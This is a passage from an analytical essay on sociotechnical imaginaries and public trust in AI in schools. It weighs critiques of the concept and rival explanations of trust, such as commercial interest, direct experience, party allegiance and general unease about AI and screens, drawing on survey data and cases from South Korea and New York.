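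Jasanoff and Simmet reply that the original study of nuclear power was meant to examine how ordinary people come to accept a national vision, without assuming that they had. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society recommends studying controversies, which can reveal what less powerful people want. South Korea's petition and New York's consultation showed this by recording demands that appeared in no official plan. But people who sign petitions have the time and motivation to do so, and a parent who is happy with the school's reading app probably won't write to the chancellor.

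Official documents are still the right evidence for some questions. A district's strategy document is a reasonable guide to what the district will buy, because the people who write it also control the budget, but it is not much use for predicting whether parents will trust the purchase.

### Has the term become too broad?

By December 2021, 1,823 publications had cited the two works that introduced and revised the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries. Hendriks and colleagues closely examined 612 journal articles and found that only half of them really used it. Most of the rest relied on other concepts and mentioned imaginaries in passing.

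Jasanoff saw the risk of calling every prediction an imaginary, so she required that a community adopt a vision before it counts as one. Carrigan doubts that this helps. Researchers call a vision communal because they can see that it has spread, so the word cannot also explain why it spread. Carrigan adds that the parts of the definition can vary independently. A vision might have strong institutional support but few believers, or the reverse. One group can also hold competing visions, as New York's teachers' union did.

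The best response to Carrigan's criticism is to report separately how widely a vision is shared, how it is promoted and how firmly institutions support it. The vision behind South Korea's AI textbooks had a legal basis, a large budget and official promotion, but many parents and teachers never shared it. New York's vision of protected childhood had months of campaigning behind it, but the policy that embodies it lasts only a year. Calling both visions imaginaries hides this difference. If the parts are separated, we can also predict that a vision that depends mainly on institutions should fade quickly when they withdraw support, while one that many people share should outlast the officials who adopted it.

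### Do the critics have a vision too?

Scholars who study other people's visions also have their own. Mamlok fears a "technocratic" education and wants one that sustains democratic societies. Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries to critical researchers, using a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does to marginalised communities. The institute's members "dare to imagine better futures", in which communities help create technology and can refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev think some critical scholarship encourages its own kind of fatalism by suggesting that the harms of AI are too deeply rooted for regulation to work. They chose one text to represent each group, so this criticism may be unfair to many critical scholars.

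A vision can lead people to test AI more strictly than they test ordinary schooling, though this does not make their criticism wrong. In *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools*, the Century Foundation, a think tank, cites an analysis by the online safety company Securly, which found that about one in five student interactions with generative AI involved cheating, self-harm, bullying or other problematic behaviour. Students also cheat and bully each other without AI, so the figure does not show whether AI made anything worse. Similarly, a school that required a chatbot to produce a gain of 0.3 standard deviations to prove its benefit would be setting a standard that most of the school's other programmes could not meet.

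Critics can reasonably reply that new products deserve more suspicion. A company has a motive to exaggerate, a contract may be hard to cancel, and parents already know roughly what a class teacher does. This is a good argument if schools apply it to every new product, including printed reading schemes. If they apply it only to AI, they need another reason, such as the amount of data AI collects. Mamlok is at least consistent in directing the same criticism at standardisation and business methods in schools generally.

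Critics may also change what they study. In the Future Earth interview *'To be inclusive, you need more voices'*, Jasanoff describes how analysis and behaviour influence each other. Scholars have spent years criticising the idea that AI is inevitable, and New York's campaigners made the same criticism. If campaigners learn from scholars to talk about visions, researchers who later interview them may hear their own theory repeated and take it as confirmation.

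### What else could explain trust?

Most rival explanations predict whether people will support or oppose AI. An explanation based on shared visions should also predict what evidence people ask for. Approval ratings alone therefore cannot show which explanation is right, but the tests in the table could.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts that a vision does not | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
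| Commercial interest | Organisations change their standards when their income changes, even if their stated aims stay the same | Compare a group's published criteria before and after it gains or loses company funding |
| Direct experience | People who use the same tool come to agree about it, whatever they want from schools | Give people with opposing visions the same tool for a term and see whether their verdicts converge |
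| Party allegiance | Support for a policy depends on which party proposes it | Describe the same policy to everyone but vary the party named as its sponsor |
| General attitude to AI | People judge a school chatbot much as they judge AI in offices or hospitals | Measure general attitudes first, then see whether a person's vision for schools improves the prediction |
| General attitude to screens | Parents object to a tablet app without AI but accept AI that only produces paper | Offer parents a choice between an AI-written paper worksheet and an AI-free app |

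#### Commercial interest

Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that influential groups use results from AI research opportunistically to build visions that steer decisions in their favour. On this view, a vision is more like advertising than a cause of judgements. This account fits companies and publishers well but does not easily explain parents, who usually aren't selling anything.

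The American Federation of Teachers is a harder case. It called for limits on AI in schools despite taking money from AI companies, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that funding determines a group's position. But the companies were paying for teacher training, and the strictest limits applied to young children, so the union could protect both its funding and its principles. A better test would be how the union responds when the two conflict, for example if evidence showed that the AI tools teachers use made their lessons worse.

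#### Direct experience

Heavy users of AI are less negative about it than other people. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34 percent of heavy users had negative views of AI, compared with 47 percent of light users and 46 percent of non-users. Good experiences may have improved heavy users' views, but people who already liked AI probably use it more. Light users were about as negative as non-users, so a little experience does not seem to be enough to improve people's views.

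Views of AI have also worsened as more people use it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who never did fell from 51 to 38 percent. The following March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number saw more harm than good in AI's effect on education and on their daily lives. Using AI could still improve each user's view of it if something else, such as news about jobs, was worsening everyone's. Only surveys that follow the same people over time could separate these two effects.

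Experience and vision are also hard to separate because a vision affects what counts as a fault. When a chatbot refuses to give the answer to a homework problem, a student in a hurry may think it is broken, while a parent who values effort may think it is working as it should. Some faults, however, are obvious to everyone, whatever their vision of education, such as the textbooks that would not load for Korean students.

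#### Party allegiance

Political party explains less in the United States than it seems to in South Korea. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so. But in the Annenberg survey, the share with negative views differed by seven points between Democrats (45 percent) and Republicans (38 percent), and by 21 points between adults under 30 (53 percent) and those over 64 (32 percent).

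The gap could widen if AI in schools becomes a party issue. A Republican president has promoted it and a Democratic mayor has restricted it, so voters may start to adopt their leaders' views. If they did, opinion would move soon after a leader changed position, even among parents whose hopes for their children had not changed.

#### General attitudes to AI and screens

The strongest rival explanation is general unease about AI, because it is so widespread. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent of American adults held that view in February 2026, while only 2 percent thought AI was advancing too slowly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a similar result from an Economist/YouGov poll that May, in which 71 percent thought AI development was moving too fast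 and pessimism cut across political groups. Parents who feel this way might support a pause in schools without having thought much about education. The Institute for Family Studies found that support for a pause was not confined to parents of elementary school children. If a vision of protected childhood were the main reason, support should fall noticeably as children get older.

But unease does not explain why people accept some uses of AI in schools and reject others. In the 2025 poll that found falling support for AI in lesson planning, nearly six in ten adults said it was very important for schools to teach students about technology such as AI and responsible social media use, and another quarter called it somewhat important, Sparks reports. Similarly, many parents want schools to teach AI skills but ban chatbots during the school day. Someone who simply disliked AI would have little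 reason to want both. Perhaps the national mood determines how much people trust AI overall, while their ideas about what school is for determine which uses they accept.

Concern about AI is also hard to separate from concern about screens. New York and Los Angeles restricted AI and screen time in the same year, often in response to the same campaigners, so neither case shows which one parents cared about more. A school could help separate the two at a single parents' evening by offering a choice between an AI-written paper worksheet and a tablet app made without AI. Parents who chose the worksheet would probably be worried about screens. Those who chose the app would be worried about AI, and the school could then ask them what evidence would change their minds.
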